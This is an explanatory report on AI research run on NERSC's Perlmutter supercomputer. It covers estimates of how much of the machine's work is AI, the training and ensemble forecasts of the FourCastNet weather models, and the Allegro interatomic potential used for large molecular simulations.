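# AI for Science on NERSC's Perlmutter Supercomputer

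## What is Perlmutter, and how much of its work is AI?

Perlmutter is the main supercomputer of the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC), which provides computing for the US Department of Energy's Office of Science. It is at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California and is named after Saul Perlmutter, an astrophysicist there who shared the 2011 Nobel Prize in Physics for discovering that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The machine ranked fifth in the world when it debuted in 2021 and nineteenth by November 2024 (Deslippe, 2025, *NERSC Overview*). More than 10,000 researchers use NERSC. They simulate materials, fusion plasmas, the climate and subatomic particles, and analyze data from telescopes and particle colliders. A growing number train AI models.

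### The machine and who gets time on it

A supercomputer consists of many separate computers, called nodes, connected by a fast network. Perlmutter has two kinds of node. Each of its 1,792 GPU nodes contains one ordinary AMD processor (CPU) and four NVIDIA A100 GPUs, for a total of 7,168 GPUs. A GPU is a chip that carries out thousands of calculations at once. The other 3,072 nodes each have two CPUs and no GPUs. Most of the GPUs have 40 gigabytes of memory, but those in 256 of the GPU nodes have 80, so they can hold larger AI models.

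Anyone whose research is relevant to the Office of Science may apply for time if they can show they need what the center offers. Program managers in the Office of Science allocate 80% of the time. The department's Advanced Scientific Computing Research office awards another 10% by competition, and NERSC distributes the last 10% for strategic purposes. AI has no fixed share. A fusion group training a neural network can apply to the same program manager as one simulating a plasma.

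GPU work is naturally measured in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU reserved for one hour, whether or not it is busy. NERSC often counts in node-hours instead, and one GPU node-hour equals four GPU-hours because each GPU node has four GPUs. If all 7,168 GPUs ran around the clock for a year, they would supply about 63 million GPU-hours. Maintenance makes the real supply somewhat smaller, but 63 million is a useful figure for judging the size of every project in the following pages.

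In its 2026 call for AI for Science proposals, NERSC offered each accepted project an initial allocation of up to 10,000 GPU node-hours (40,000 GPU-hours). That is about 0.06% of a year's supply, enough to run every GPU on Perlmutter for five and a half hours or one node for almost fourteen months. People who had never used NERSC could apply, though NERSC asked for proof-of-concept results. Projects that could use more time well might receive it. NERSC also offered each project up to 20,000 CPU node-hours to produce public datasets on which others could train models. The largest AI users get far more time. David Baker's protein-design group, for example, used 1.5 million GPU-hours, over 2% of a year's supply.

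NERSC also helps research teams adapt their software to its machines, through the NERSC Science Acceleration Program (NESAP). A team in the program gets early access to new hardware, working time with NERSC staff and the vendors' engineers, and in many cases a postdoc. One branch, NESAP for Learning, is for AI. Before Perlmutter arrived, about 90% of the proposals for the Perlmutter round mentioned machine learning, according to *NERSC-10 Workload Analysis* (Austin, Bhimji and colleagues, 2020). Two of NESAP's postdocs were Jaideep Pathak, who worked on the FourCastNet weather model and later moved to NVIDIA, and Brandon Wood, who worked on models of catalysts and later moved to Meta.

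### Precision and parallelism

Computers store a number with a fractional part in a fixed number of bits. FP64, or double precision, uses 64 bits and keeps about 16 decimal digits. FP32 keeps about seven and FP16 about three. A simulation that advances in millions of small steps often needs FP64, because rounding errors accumulate. Training a neural network requires much less precision, so AI mostly uses 32 or 16 bits.

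Computers can do arithmetic faster on coarser numbers. One arithmetic operation on such numbers is a FLOP, and a petaFLOP/s is 10^15 of them per second. An A100 can do 9.7 trillion operations per second in FP64 and 19.5 trillion in FP32. It also has tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying matrices, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's computation. *Longitudinal Data Analytics of HPC Systems and Applications* (Cankur, 2026) lists their top speed as 19.5 trillion operations per second in FP64 and about 312 trillion in FP16. This 16-fold gap matters a good deal when estimating how much AI the machine runs.

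Larger models train on many GPUs. In data parallelism, each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works through different training examples, and the GPUs then combine their updates to the model. In model parallelism, several GPUs split a model or an input that is too big for one GPU's memory. Big runs can use both, as FourCastNet did.

### How many users work with AI

AI's share of Perlmutter's work can be measured in users, jobs, GPU-hours or arithmetic operations, and these shares can differ widely. *Analyzing GPU Utilization in HPC Workloads* (Sencan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) examined 118,276 jobs from Perlmutter's regular queue in July 2024. It did not separate AI from simulation, but it shows that job counts are a poor guide to computing time, since 80% of the jobs ran on a single node and together used only 18% of the node-hours.

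The evidence suggests that roughly a tenth of NERSC's users work with AI, and that AI accounts for at least a few percent of Perlmutter's GPU jobs. None of the studies described here measures AI's share of GPU-hours across the whole machine, which would be the most useful figure.

The longest record of users comes from software monitoring. Most AI research code is written in Python, and Python programs must import the libraries they use, such as PyTorch or TensorFlow for building neural networks. NERSC logs these imports, whether the library is NERSC's installation or the user's private copy (Farrell, Subramanian and Bhimji, 2024, *AI Software Usage at NERSC*). Between May and November 2024, the log recorded more than 1,000 different PyTorch users, about twice as many as for TensorFlow. The "tenth" comes from dividing this PyTorch count by a user base of somewhat over 10,000.

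The number of people using deep-learning libraries at NERSC rose more than tenfold from 2017 to 2021, according to *Scientific AI at Supercomputing Scale* (Bhimji, Farrell and colleagues, 2023). In September 2024 Harrington, in *HPC+AI for Science at NERSC*, put the increase since 2017 at 20-fold, and in December Farrell and colleagues put it at more than 30-fold. A rise that large in three months is unlikely, so the two estimates probably cover different periods or libraries, and the multiple is only rough. NERSC's user base also grew, from nearly 4,300 active users in the 2018 data to more than 10,000. If those user totals are comparable, growth in the user base accounts for a bit more than a doubling of AI users, and the rest comes from a larger share of users taking up deep learning.

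Import monitoring counts a person who tried PyTorch once the same as a person who trains on thousands of GPUs. It also misses some jobs, including those the scheduler stops at their time limit. Long training runs often end this way, and a new job then resumes from the last saved state. On NERSC's earlier machines, jobs that reached their limit used 25% of all node-hours. Missing these jobs probably has little effect on a count of users, since most people who train models also run short tests that finish normally, but it would badly distort a count of hours.

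NERSC also surveys its users about machine learning every two years. In the first survey, in 2018, 120 of 168 respondents used NERSC for machine learning or wanted to. In 2024, 37% of the more than 200 respondents said they had AI "in production" for science, rather than still in development. Most of the use cases involved training a model from scratch instead of adapting an existing one. Most also used designs other than the transformer, the architecture behind large language models, although transformers and pre-trained models were both becoming more common.

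These percentages cannot be generalized to all NERSC users. The survey drew 200 answers from more than 10,000 users, or about 2%, and people who care about AI were presumably more likely to respond. The questions also cover work done at other centers. The survey is better evidence of how mature the AI work is among those who do it. Wolf (2026) still quoted the 37% figure in June 2026 in *Inside NERSC at Berkeley Lab*, published on the website of ClearML, a company whose software NERSC uses.

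### How many jobs and GPU-hours

The baseline predates Perlmutter. To plan its next purchase, NERSC analyzed the 2018 logs of its older machines, Cori and Edison. Austin and colleagues reported that in 2017 TensorFlow, Keras, Torch and scikit-learn together made up less than 0.3% of the workload, the only machine learning figure in their results. They don't state the unit. It is most likely node-hours, which they use to rank individual codes, but shares of jobs and node-hours can differ widely. Python appeared in about a quarter of jobs but accounted for only 4.2% of node-hours, and 85% of those hours belonged to two projects in which Python only coordinated compiled simulation codes.

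*Longitudinal Analysis of GPU Workloads on Perlmutter*, by Cankur, Austin and Bhatele (2025), is the most direct attempt to separate Perlmutter's AI work from its other work. They collected readings from the GPUs every 10 seconds between August 16 and December 13, 2023, and matched them to the scheduler's records of 345,154 jobs. They labelled a job as machine learning if its submission command contained any of 18 keywords, such as "pytorch", "epoch", "bert" or "training". Cankur later reported in a dissertation that this method labelled 2.62% of jobs as machine learning.

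This is probably too low. A job whose command is just "python run.py" isn't labeled as AI, and many scripts have names like that. Jobs without a neural network can also be labeled as AI by mistake, since their commands may contain words like "detection" or "activation". Cankur acknowledges both problems. The 2025 paper also included only completed jobs, which seems to exclude the same training runs that import monitoring misses.

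Machine learning's share is larger when measured in GPU-hours. A chart in Cankur's dissertation groups machine-learning and other jobs by how busy they kept their GPUs. The numbers on its bars add up to 253 machine-learning jobs out of 9,652 (the 2.62%) and roughly 30,000 GPU-hours out of 214,000, or 14%. The average machine-learning job therefore used about six times as many GPU-hours as the average other job. Machine-learning jobs also made better use of the hardware, with about three quarters of their GPU-hours going to jobs that kept their GPUs at least 70% busy on average, compared with 8% for other jobs.

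The chart suggests that AI's share of the hours is likely to be well above its share of the jobs, but the 14% figure is too uncertain to settle the size of that share. It is based on only 9,652 of the 345,154 jobs, and their 214,000 GPU-hours are about 1% of what Perlmutter's GPUs could supply in those four months. With so few jobs, a handful of large training runs could change the percentage substantially.

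### What the arithmetic shows

Another approach is to measure what the chips are doing instead of relying on job names. Each A100 has counters that record how much of the time its FP16, FP32, FP64 and tensor circuits are active. In *System-Wide Roofline Profiling* (2024), Austin, Kulkarni and colleagues sampled these counters every second on all the nodes with 40-gigabyte GPUs throughout July 2024, which gave about 16 billion samples from more than 135,000 jobs. They discarded the samples in which every arithmetic counter was zero, because a monitoring fault produced false zeros. For the rest, they multiplied each circuit's activity by its top speed to estimate how many operations it had done.

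| Circuit | Top speed (trillion operations per second) | Share of estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 78 | 0.5% |
| FP32 | 19.5 | 35.9% |
| FP64 | 9.7 | 33.4% |
| Tensor cores, counted as FP64 | 19.5 | 30.2% |

If the last two rows are combined, FP64 accounts for about two thirds of the operations and FP32 for about one third, while FP16 is rare. 16-bit arithmetic is typical of AI and unusual in simulation, but because of how the tensor cores are counted, the rarity of FP16 does not show that Perlmutter runs hardly any AI.

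The tensor counter records that the tensor cores are active, but not at which precision. Austin and colleagues assigned all of this activity to FP64. They argued that the ordinary FP16 circuits were used too little for there to be much 16-bit tensor work, that tensor cores cannot do FP32, and that TF32, a reduced-precision format NVIDIA introduced with AI in mind, is presumably rare among simulations. They ruled out TF32 by assuming that the workload is simulation, which is the question here. Low activity in the FP16 circuits is also weaker evidence against 16-bit tensor work in AI than in simulation, because a neural network can do its matrix multiplications on the tensor cores in 16 bits and much of the remaining arithmetic in FP32. Austin and colleagues mention the possibility of reduced-precision tensor work and think it unlikely to be widespread. Yet when they profiled DeepCAM, an AI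 benchmark that learns to recognize weather patterns in climate simulations, they counted its tensor activity as FP16.

A small mistake in this assignment would greatly change the result, because the tensor cores are 16 times as fast in FP16 as in FP64. If one tenth of the tensor activity was 16-bit, the same method would put 16-bit arithmetic at about a third of all operations on these GPUs. The true fraction is unknown, so this example is not an estimate of the AI share, but it shows that the 0.5% figure is unreliable.

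Another measurement is also consistent with an undercount. Matrix multiplication normally involves many operations for each byte fetched from memory, but the tensor work on Perlmutter had a median of 0.2 operations per byte, lower than the 3.2 for ordinary FP64. Austin and colleagues marked the number with "why?!" in their slides. Counting fast 16-bit work as slow FP64 work would make the figure too low, but inefficient code could also produce a low figure.

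A better test comes from Cankur, who sorted 75,703 jobs from March 2025 by the circuits they used. Only 178 made appreciable use of the FP16 circuits, but about 21,000 used the tensor cores. Roughly 7,200 of those 21,000 showed no appreciable FP64 activity, using the tensor cores either alone or with FP32. That is a third of the jobs with tensor activity and 9% of all jobs. Most of them are probably not FP64 simulations, because in the benchmark simulations that Austin and colleagues ran, the codes that did FP64 work on the tensor cores also did ordinary FP64 work. Some of the 7,200 may still have used FP64, since Cankur notes that very light use can fall below the threshold. Even so, AI is the most plausible source of much of this group, and 9% is much more than the keyword search found.

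The counters also suggest an upper limit on AI's share of jobs. In late 2023, 61.5% of jobs used FP64 circuits, and in March 2025 about 64% did. A few AI models for chemistry and physics run in FP64, but most of these jobs must be conventional simulation, so AI is unlikely to have made up much more than a third of jobs in either period. The July 2024 study also left out the 80-gigabyte GPUs, which probably ran some of the larger models.

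Electricity use would probably be a misleading way to compare AI with simulation on Perlmutter. *Comparing Power Signatures of HPC Workloads* (2023) profiles the power use of selected scientific programs on the machine, including both simulations and machine learning. The simulations typically drew more power on average, while the power draw of the machine-learning programs rose and fell as training moved from one epoch (a full pass through the data) to the next. If the selection is typical, AI's share of electricity use would be smaller than its share of GPU-hours.

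### Doudna

Perlmutter's successor, Doudna, is a Dell system with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin chips, and its designers aim for more than ten times Perlmutter's performance on work that combines simulation, AI and experimental data. In June 2026, Wolf said Doudna was scheduled to be delivered in late 2026 and to open to its first users in 2027. NERSC had already received a pilot system called Cech by then.

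## How did FourCastNet learn to forecast the weather, and what did Perlmutter contribute?

FourCastNet is a series of AI weather models that NVIDIA built with Berkeley Lab, Caltech and other partners. Perlmutter ran the 2021 pilot, the fastest run of a 2022 scaling study, and a 7,424-member ensemble forecast of summer 2023. It supplied only about 9% of the GPU-hours for training the latest version, FourCastNet 3.

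Conventional weather models, such as the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' leading Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), solve the equations of atmospheric physics on a global grid. FourCastNet is a neural operator, a neural network that learns to map one field, such as the current atmosphere, to another, such as the atmosphere six hours later. It contains no physics equations. It was trained on ERA5, the European center's hourly reconstruction of past global weather, which combines observations with a physics model.

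Researchers from Berkeley Lab, Caltech and NVIDIA used up to 128 Perlmutter GPUs for the pilot, according to NERSC's *Perlmutter-Powered Deep-Learning Model Speeds Extreme Weather Predictions*. Their model forecast winds and pressures up to five days ahead at 30-kilometer resolution, about ten times finer than earlier AI models of global weather. In a test on Hurricane Matthew of 2016, its predicted winds and track stayed within the uncertainty of the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts. One storm is weak evidence of accuracy, and the team was still comparing the model with conventional models. Pathak led the project with Karthik Kashinath, who had moved from NERSC to NVIDIA.

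### One six-hour step

The full model followed in February 2022, when Pathak, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, described its design and accuracy. A few months later Kurth, Subramanian and colleagues (2022), in *FourCastNet*, a second paper with the same short title, scaled up a more detailed version. Both versions take in 20 variables, including winds, temperatures, pressures and humidity, on a grid of 720 × 1440 points. That is about 21 million numbers for one moment of the world's weather. In the more detailed version, a forecast step goes like this:

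1. The network cuts the map into patches of 4 × 4 grid points. Each patch holds 320 numbers (16 points times 20 variables), which the network converts into a list of 1,024 numbers called a token. There are 180 × 360 patches, so 64,800 tokens.
2. A Fourier transform rewrites the grid of tokens as a sum of waves, from very long ones to ones only a few patches long. The strength of each wave depends on every token, so this step mixes information from all over the globe.
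3. A small neural network adjusts each wave by mixing its 1,024 channels, as the positions in the list are called. It uses the same weights for every wave.
4. The inverse transform turns the waves back into a map of tokens, and a second small network mixes the channels within each token.
5. The network repeats steps 2 to 4 in a series of layers (12 in Pathak and colleagues' version). A final layer then turns each token back into a patch of weather, now six hours later.

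The Fourier transform saves computation. An ordinary transformer compares every token with every other, which for 64,800 tokens means 4.2 billion pairs in each layer. The work in a Fourier transform grows only as N log N, which is about a million for the same number of tokens, up to a constant factor. Fine detail still takes a lot of computation, so Pathak and colleagues used 8 × 8 patches, which gave them only a quarter as many tokens.

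Training had two main stages. In pre-training, the longer stage, the network learned to predict the weather six hours ahead from about 54,000 examples from 1979 to 2015. In fine-tuning, it predicted two steps in a row, using its first prediction as the input for the second. Both stages, plus training a separate model for rain and snow, took about 16 hours on 64 A100s, or 1,024 GPU-hours. All of Perlmutter's GPUs could do that in under nine minutes. Pathak and colleagues don't say where they trained the final model, but they thank the staff of Perlmutter, NVIDIA's Selene and the Jülich center in Germany.

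FourCastNet forecasts a week in 28 steps, using each output as the next input. Errors carry over between steps and can grow, because the atmosphere is chaotic and small differences in its state become large within days. The network's imperfect predictions also differ somewhat from the ERA5 maps it mostly trained on, which makes them harder inputs to forecast from. Fine-tuning on two steps reduces this second problem but doesn't remove the error growth caused by chaos.

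Pathak and colleagues tested the model on weather from 2018. FourCastNet was roughly as accurate as IFS for about three days, then fell behind. For the first two days it was better on some measures of wind, temperature and precipitation. It did worse on extreme rain and snow, underestimating the highest amounts by about 35% on their measure, compared with about 15% for IFS.

### How far training could scale

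Kurth and colleagues tested how quickly they could train the network on thousands of GPUs. They used three supercomputers, all with A100s. The last column below divides each machine's peak speed by the number of GPUs.

| Machine | Location | GPUs at peak | Peak speed (petaFLOP/s) | Trillion operations per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perlmutter | Berkeley Lab | 3,808 | 140.8 | 37 |
| JUWELS Booster | Jülich, Germany | 3,072 | 99.1 | 32 |
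| Selene | NVIDIA, California | 1,024 | 91.8 | 90 |

Perlmutter reached the highest total speed, using 62% of the GPUs it then had. A single A100 training alone reached 160 trillion operations per second, but at full scale each GPU on Perlmutter ran at less than a quarter of that rate. The absolute speeds are somewhat uncertain, because dividing the operation count that Kurth and colleagues list for one step by the time they give for it yields a tenth of the 160 trillion. The most likely explanation is a misprinted unit.

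Communication caused most of the slowdown. With data parallelism, more copies of the model mean more traffic between nodes. Model parallelism reduces the number of copies, but the GPUs that share one copy must exchange partial results within each layer, and the next calculation can't start until these arrive. Communication took 0% of the time when the model ran on one GPU, 19% when two GPUs shared it, 34% with four and 51% with eight.

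The best compromise depended on the network. Perlmutter and JUWELS Booster had much faster links within a node than between nodes, so splitting each copy of the model across a node's four GPUs worked better than splitting it across two. On Selene, where the two speeds were closer, running more copies worked better. Harrington notes in *HPC+AI for Earth Sciences at NERSC* that developers of large language models combine the two kinds of parallelism in a similar way. Perlmutter was unfinished at the time, with two network adapters in each GPU node. Each node now has four, according to Harrington's 2024 slides, so the same test might go better today.

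The headline training time of 67.4 minutes came from a run on 3,072 GPUs of JUWELS Booster. It covers only pre-training and leaves out start-up, which took about 11 minutes on Perlmutter at the largest scale. Kurth and colleagues estimated that a baseline run without model parallelism, on batches of 32 examples, would take about 40 hours. If that means 32 GPUs with one example each, the fast run used about 2.7 times as many GPU-hours. For researchers who want to try many designs, getting results sooner can be worth the extra GPU-hours for each design.

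### "80,000 times faster"

Kurth and colleagues also reported that FourCastNet produces an ensemble forecast 80,000 times faster than IFS. An ensemble forecast is a set of forecasts, called members, made from slightly different starting states or models. If 30 of 100 members predict a storm, the estimated chance of a storm is 30%.

The IFS figure in the comparison comes from a run in which 1,530 nodes took 82 minutes to produce 51 forecasts of 15 days each. That is 7.5 million node-seconds, or 9,840 per forecast day, so 100 one-day forecasts would need 984,000. FourCastNet made 100 one-day forecasts in 12.4 seconds on one node of Selene, not Perlmutter, so IFS needs about 79,000 times as many node-seconds. Pathak and colleagues had earlier timed their less detailed version at 7 seconds on one Perlmutter node, which gives a ratio of about 140,000.

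A node is a poor unit for comparing the two models because each IFS node had two older Intel CPUs, while the Selene node had eight A100 GPUs. By Kurth and colleagues' own estimates, IFS used about 9,000 times as much energy as FourCastNet. But IFS also ran on a finer grid, at 18 kilometers compared with roughly 30 for FourCastNet. Pathak and colleagues say that doubling the resolution of a physics model multiplies the computation it needs by almost 12. By that rule, IFS at 30 kilometers would need about a sixth as much computation, and FourCastNet's energy advantage would shrink to roughly 1,500-fold. IFS also calculates more than 150 variables at over 50 heights, compared with FourCastNet's 20 variables at a handful of heights, and it was more accurate beyond the first few days.

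The comparison also leaves out training, which took Pathak and colleagues 1,024 GPU-hours, or about 920,000 node-seconds on four-GPU nodes. That is a little less than the estimate for IFS's 100 one-day forecasts, so a weather center using FourCastNet would almost immediately save more compute than training used. A larger omission is that FourCastNet depends on physics models for its training data and for the starting state of each forecast, so it can't simply replace them.

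### A forecast with 7,424 members

Even a thousandfold saving allows ensembles far larger than the roughly 50-member ensembles IFS uses. Small ensembles are adequate for ordinary weather but contain few examples of rare events. The Huge Ensembles project (HENS), a collaboration of NERSC, other Berkeley Lab scientists, NVIDIA and Indiana University under NESAP, aimed to produce thousands of members.

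*Huge Ensembles Part I* (Mahesh, Collins and colleagues, 2024) used a successor to FourCastNet's network called a spherical Fourier neural operator. The transform in the 2022 model treats the map as a flat sheet whose opposite edges join, as if the North Pole bordered the South Pole. The newer network uses waves defined on a sphere, which slows the build-up of errors over many steps. It predicts 74 variables and has 1.1 billion learned weights.

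An ensemble is only useful if its members differ by about as much as real forecasts err. Adding random noise to the starting state doesn't achieve this, because the resulting forecasts stay too close together. Mahesh and colleagues used "bred vectors", which pick out the differences that grow fastest. They took the weather from 12 hours before the start and added smooth random noise to one variable. They then made one six-hour forecast with the noise and one without, and subtracted one from the other. They scaled the difference to a set size, added it to the next state and repeated the process. At the start time, they made two starting states by adding the final difference to the weather map and subtracting it from the same map.

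The team also varied the model by training 34 networks from scratch, since networks that start with different random weights end up making somewhat different forecasts. The spread of the forecasts stopped growing at about 29 networks, so they used 29. With 128 bred vectors for each network, the ensemble has 29 × 128 × 2 = 7,424 members.

Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Huge Ensembles Part II*, ran all 7,424 ensemble members for 15 days from each of the 92 days of June, July and August 2023, then the hottest summer on record. These runs took three days on 256 of Perlmutter's GPUs, or 18,432 GPU-hours, about 0.03% of what the machine can supply in a year. NERSC's *Huge Ensembles for Extreme Weather Prediction* also reports the use of 256 Perlmutter GPUs. Training took far more computing time. Each network needed 16 hours on 256 A100s, so all 34 needed about 139,000 GPU-hours. Mahesh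 and colleagues acknowledge NERSC's resources but don't name the machine that trained the networks. It was probably Perlmutter, since it has enough of the 80-gigabyte A100s they used, but Selene does too.

Storage was nearly as much of a problem as computation. Each starting date produced 21 terabytes of forecasts in 45 minutes, and the team had only 100 terabytes of fast temporary disk. Ordinary copying to long-term storage took about four hours per date, so the disk would soon have filled. Globus, a parallel transfer tool, cut this to 15 minutes, and the team could move one date's forecasts while the GPUs worked on the next. Mahesh and colleagues put the total output at about 2 petabytes, but NERSC says it was more than 3.

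HENS does not improve on IFS in average accuracy. On four of five variables, forecasts from a 58-member version were about as good as IFS ensemble forecasts made 12 to 18 hours further ahead. Increasing the ensemble from 58 to 7,424 members improved the overall score by less than 5%.

The larger ensemble gives more precise estimates of the chance of rare weather. Ten days before August 23, 2023, 10 of 58 members predicted extreme heat near Shreveport, Louisiana, a 17% chance. With so few members, the 95% confidence interval ran from 8.6% to 28%. In the full ensemble, 1,340 of 7,424 members predicted it, and the interval narrowed to between 17.1% and 18.9%. This interval accounts only for random variation in the choice of members, and running more members won't reveal any bias that all the networks share.

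Kansas City had a humid heatwave on the same day. The air temperature was about 34°C and the heat index, which combines heat with humidity, reached 43°C. Ten days earlier, both ensembles had forecast warmer weather than usual, but no IFS member matched both the temperature and the humidity. Some HENS members matched both, while others predicted a hotter, drier heatwave or none at all.

Some HENS members came close to the Kansas City heatwave, but this was not a prediction in the ordinary sense, because the outcome was at the edge of the ensemble's range and nobody could have known in advance which members would be right. HENS has about 150 times as many members as IFS, so it was much more likely to include one that came close. It had the same advantage across the whole summer. In 3.5% of cases the weather was warmer than every IFS member, and HENS captured the great majority of these, while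 it missed 0.32% of cases that IFS captured. The members that match a real event are most useful afterwards, when researchers can compare them with the others to learn what caused it.

A follow-up, *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026), uses the run to describe the heat that could plausibly have occurred that summer. It does not estimate how often to expect such heat, which would require longer forecasts from more starting dates. It recommends that future huge ensembles use models trained from the start to produce ensembles, as FourCastNet 3 was.

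### FourCastNet 3

The earlier networks learned by minimizing the squared error of a single forecast. When a storm could take either of two paths, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is an average of the two, which shows a weak, blurred storm. *FourCastNet 3* (Bonev, Kurth and colleagues, 2025) changed both the training goal and the network.

FourCastNet 3 receives random noise along with the current weather, and different noise produces a different forecast. In the first stage of training it made 16 forecasts for each example, which were graded together on the continuous ranked probability score:

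CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here y is the true value, X and X′ are forecasts drawn at random from the ensemble, E is an average, and lower scores are better. The first term raises the score when forecasts are far from the true value, and the second lowers it when they are spread out. Suppose the true temperature is 22°C. Two members that both forecast 24°C score 2. If one forecasts 20°C and the other 24°C, each is still off by two degrees, but the score is 1 because the ensemble's spread correctly reflects its uncertainty.

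This score is calculated separately for each place. Shuffling the members independently at every point on the map would leave it unchanged, even though none of the resulting maps would look like real weather. Bonev and colleagues therefore added a second score for the strength of waves of each length around the globe, which rewards patterns of realistic size.

The network itself works on the sphere throughout. Some of its filters look at the neighborhood of each point, and others act on the whole globe at once, using the same spherical waves as HENS. Four local layers for every global one gave the best forecasts. A single copy is too big for an 80-gigabyte GPU, so the team divided the map among 4 GPUs at first and up to 16 later. The training had three stages:

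| Stage | Machine | GPUs | Hours | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single six-hour steps | Eos (NVIDIA) | 1,024 H100s | 78 | 79,872 |
| Four steps in a row | Perlmutter | 512 A100s | 15 | 7,680 |
| Fine-tuning on 2012–2016 | Eos (NVIDIA) | 256 H100s | 8 | 2,048 |

Perlmutter supplied 8.6% of the 89,600 GPU-hours. Its share of the arithmetic was probably smaller, because its A100 chips are older and slower than H100s. But the training stage run on Perlmutter mattered for longer forecasts, because that was when the network began to train on its own output.

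Bonev and colleagues tested 50-member ensembles on the weather of 2020. FourCastNet 3 was more accurate than the IFS ensemble and nearly as accurate as GenCast, a Google DeepMind model that makes each forecast by gradually removing noise from a random field. FourCastNet 3 makes a 15-day forecast in 60 seconds on one H100. GenCast needs 8 minutes on one of Google's AI chips and produces half as many time steps. IFS takes about an hour on 96 CPUs, though on a much finer 9-kilometer grid. FourCastNet 3 is therefore about 60 times faster than IFS in waiting time and nearly 6,000 times faster per chip. The 60-fold figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 80,000-fold one, which did not compare waiting times.

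FourCastNet 3's forecasts also stay sharp for 60 days, while those of many AI models blur or accumulate small-scale noise. They remain realistic but aren't necessarily correct, because the starting state provides little information about a particular day's weather beyond about two weeks. The model can't yet forecast rain or snow, which the 2022 version could.

GenCast was the leading AI ensemble model when Bonev and colleagues compared FourCastNet 3 with it in July 2025. FourCastNet 3 nearly matched GenCast on the weather of 2020, which put it near the top of the field at that time. The comparison doesn't establish how FourCastNet 3 ranks against the best models of 2026.

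## How is Perlmutter used to model atoms and design proteins?

In 2023, an AI-driven simulation on 5,120 of Perlmutter's GPUs modeled the 44 million atoms that make up the protein shell of an HIV particle and the water around it. Researchers working on HydraGNN, a newer and broader model of atoms, used Perlmutter only to test how well its training scales, and did their main work on the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. David Baker's protein-design group at the University of Washington has used Perlmutter heavily since 2021, long after the 2003 breakthrough at the center of Baker's Nobel Prize.

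### Replacing quantum calculations

A molecular dynamics simulation follows atoms as they move. It calculates the force on every atom, uses Newton's laws to work out where each atom will be an instant later, and repeats from the new positions. Atoms vibrate so quickly that each step can cover only about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Many biological processes take microseconds or milliseconds, so simulating them takes billions or trillions of steps.

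The slow part is calculating the forces, which depend on the quantum mechanics of electrons. The most common method is density functional theory (DFT). In its usual form, its computing time grows with the cube of the number of electrons, so a system twice as large takes eight times as long. *Scaling the leading accuracy of deep equivariant models to biomolecular simulations* (Musaelian, Johansson and colleagues, 2023) reports that routine DFT simulations reach only thousands of atoms and hundreds of picoseconds, or a few hundred thousand steps. Classical force fields, which replace quantum mechanics with simple formulas, can handle billions of atoms, but they miss quantum effects and can't follow complex chemical reactions.

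A machine-learned interatomic potential is a neural network that learns from DFT results and then predicts forces much faster. One simulation step works like this:

1. The program turns the atoms into a graph. Each atom is a node, with a link to every other atom within a cutoff distance, typically 4 to 6 ångströms (Å). An ångström is 10^-10 meters, and most atoms are one to a few ångströms across.
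2. The network looks at each atom's element and surroundings and predicts its contribution to the energy. The total energy is the sum, E = ΣE_i.
3. The force on each atom is the negative gradient of the energy, F_i = −∂E/∂r_i, where r_i is the atom's position. If moving an atom 0.01 Å to the right would lower the energy by 0.002 electronvolts (eV), the force is 0.2 eV/Å to the right.
4. The program moves the atoms according to Newton's laws and updates the graph.

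FourCastNet predicts the next state of the atmosphere directly, but a potential replaces only the force calculation in a simulation. All the forces come from a single energy function, so the simulation conserves energy, apart from small errors caused by the finite time steps.

A supercomputer can produce the DFT examples, train the network, or run simulations with the finished potential. These jobs require very different amounts of computing, so it matters which of them Perlmutter did.

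### Allegro

Musaelian and colleagues, at Harvard, trained a potential called Allegro on SPICE, a public collection of about a million DFT calculations on drug-like molecules and short protein fragments. Training took about a week on one A100, or roughly 170 GPU-hours. The large simulations ran on Perlmutter, but they don't say where the training GPU was, and they thank both NERSC and Harvard's computing group.

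Most of the accurate potentials before Allegro were hard to spread across many GPUs because they relied on message passing. In each layer of such a network, every atom receives information from its neighbors, which have already received information from theirs. With a 6 Å cutoff, an atom in liquid water has about 96 neighbors. After six layers, its energy depends on the 20,834 atoms within 36 Å. A GPU responsible for one region of space would need copies of all the atoms within 36 Å of that region, or have to exchange data with other GPUs at every layer of the network.

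Allegro stores its information on pairs of atoms instead. It splits each atom's energy into contributions from its neighbors, E_i = ΣE_ij. In each layer, the description of the pair (i, j) uses the positions of atom i's other neighbors, but not those of atom j's neighbors. Extra layers therefore add detail without enlarging the neighborhood. Each GPU needs copies only of the atoms just outside its own region (within 4 Å in this model), and the GPUs don't have to communicate in the middle of a prediction.

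The network is also equivariant, meaning that when the molecule rotates, the directions stored inside the network rotate with it. The network doesn't have to relearn the same arrangement of atoms in every orientation, so it needs fewer training examples. On liquid water, Allegro predicted forces more accurately with 133 training examples than DeepMD, an earlier non-equivariant potential, did with 133,500.

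The 44-million-atom HIV simulation ran at 8.73 steps per second. With one-femtosecond steps, a nanosecond of simulated time would take 32 hours and 163,000 GPU-hours, or about 0.26% of Perlmutter's yearly supply. A microsecond would take more than three and a half years. Musaelian and colleagues ran the simulation only long enough to measure its speed, so it produced no findings about HIV. They also simulated two smaller proteins for more than three nanoseconds, and both kept their overall shape. This is a basic check of the simulation's stability, and weaker evidence that the motions are right.

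Using more GPUs makes larger simulations possible, but it doesn't help much with longer ones. Once each GPU has fewer than about 500 atoms, it is underused, and the speed levels off at a little over 100 steps per second. At that rate, simulating one microsecond of even a small protein would take almost four months.

Allegro is much more efficient than an earlier quantum simulation but much less efficient than a classical force field. An earlier group had simulated a 62-million-atom HIV shell with an approximate quantum method at 0.0005 steps per second on 384 nodes. Allegro ran at 3.9 steps per second on 512 nodes, which is about 4,000 times as much work per node after adjusting for the number of atoms. On a 10-million-atom system made of copies of a plant virus, the classical program Desmond ran at 24 steps per second on a single GPU, while Allegro needed thousands of GPUs to reach 23. Using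 that much more hardware makes sense only where the classical formulas aren't accurate enough.

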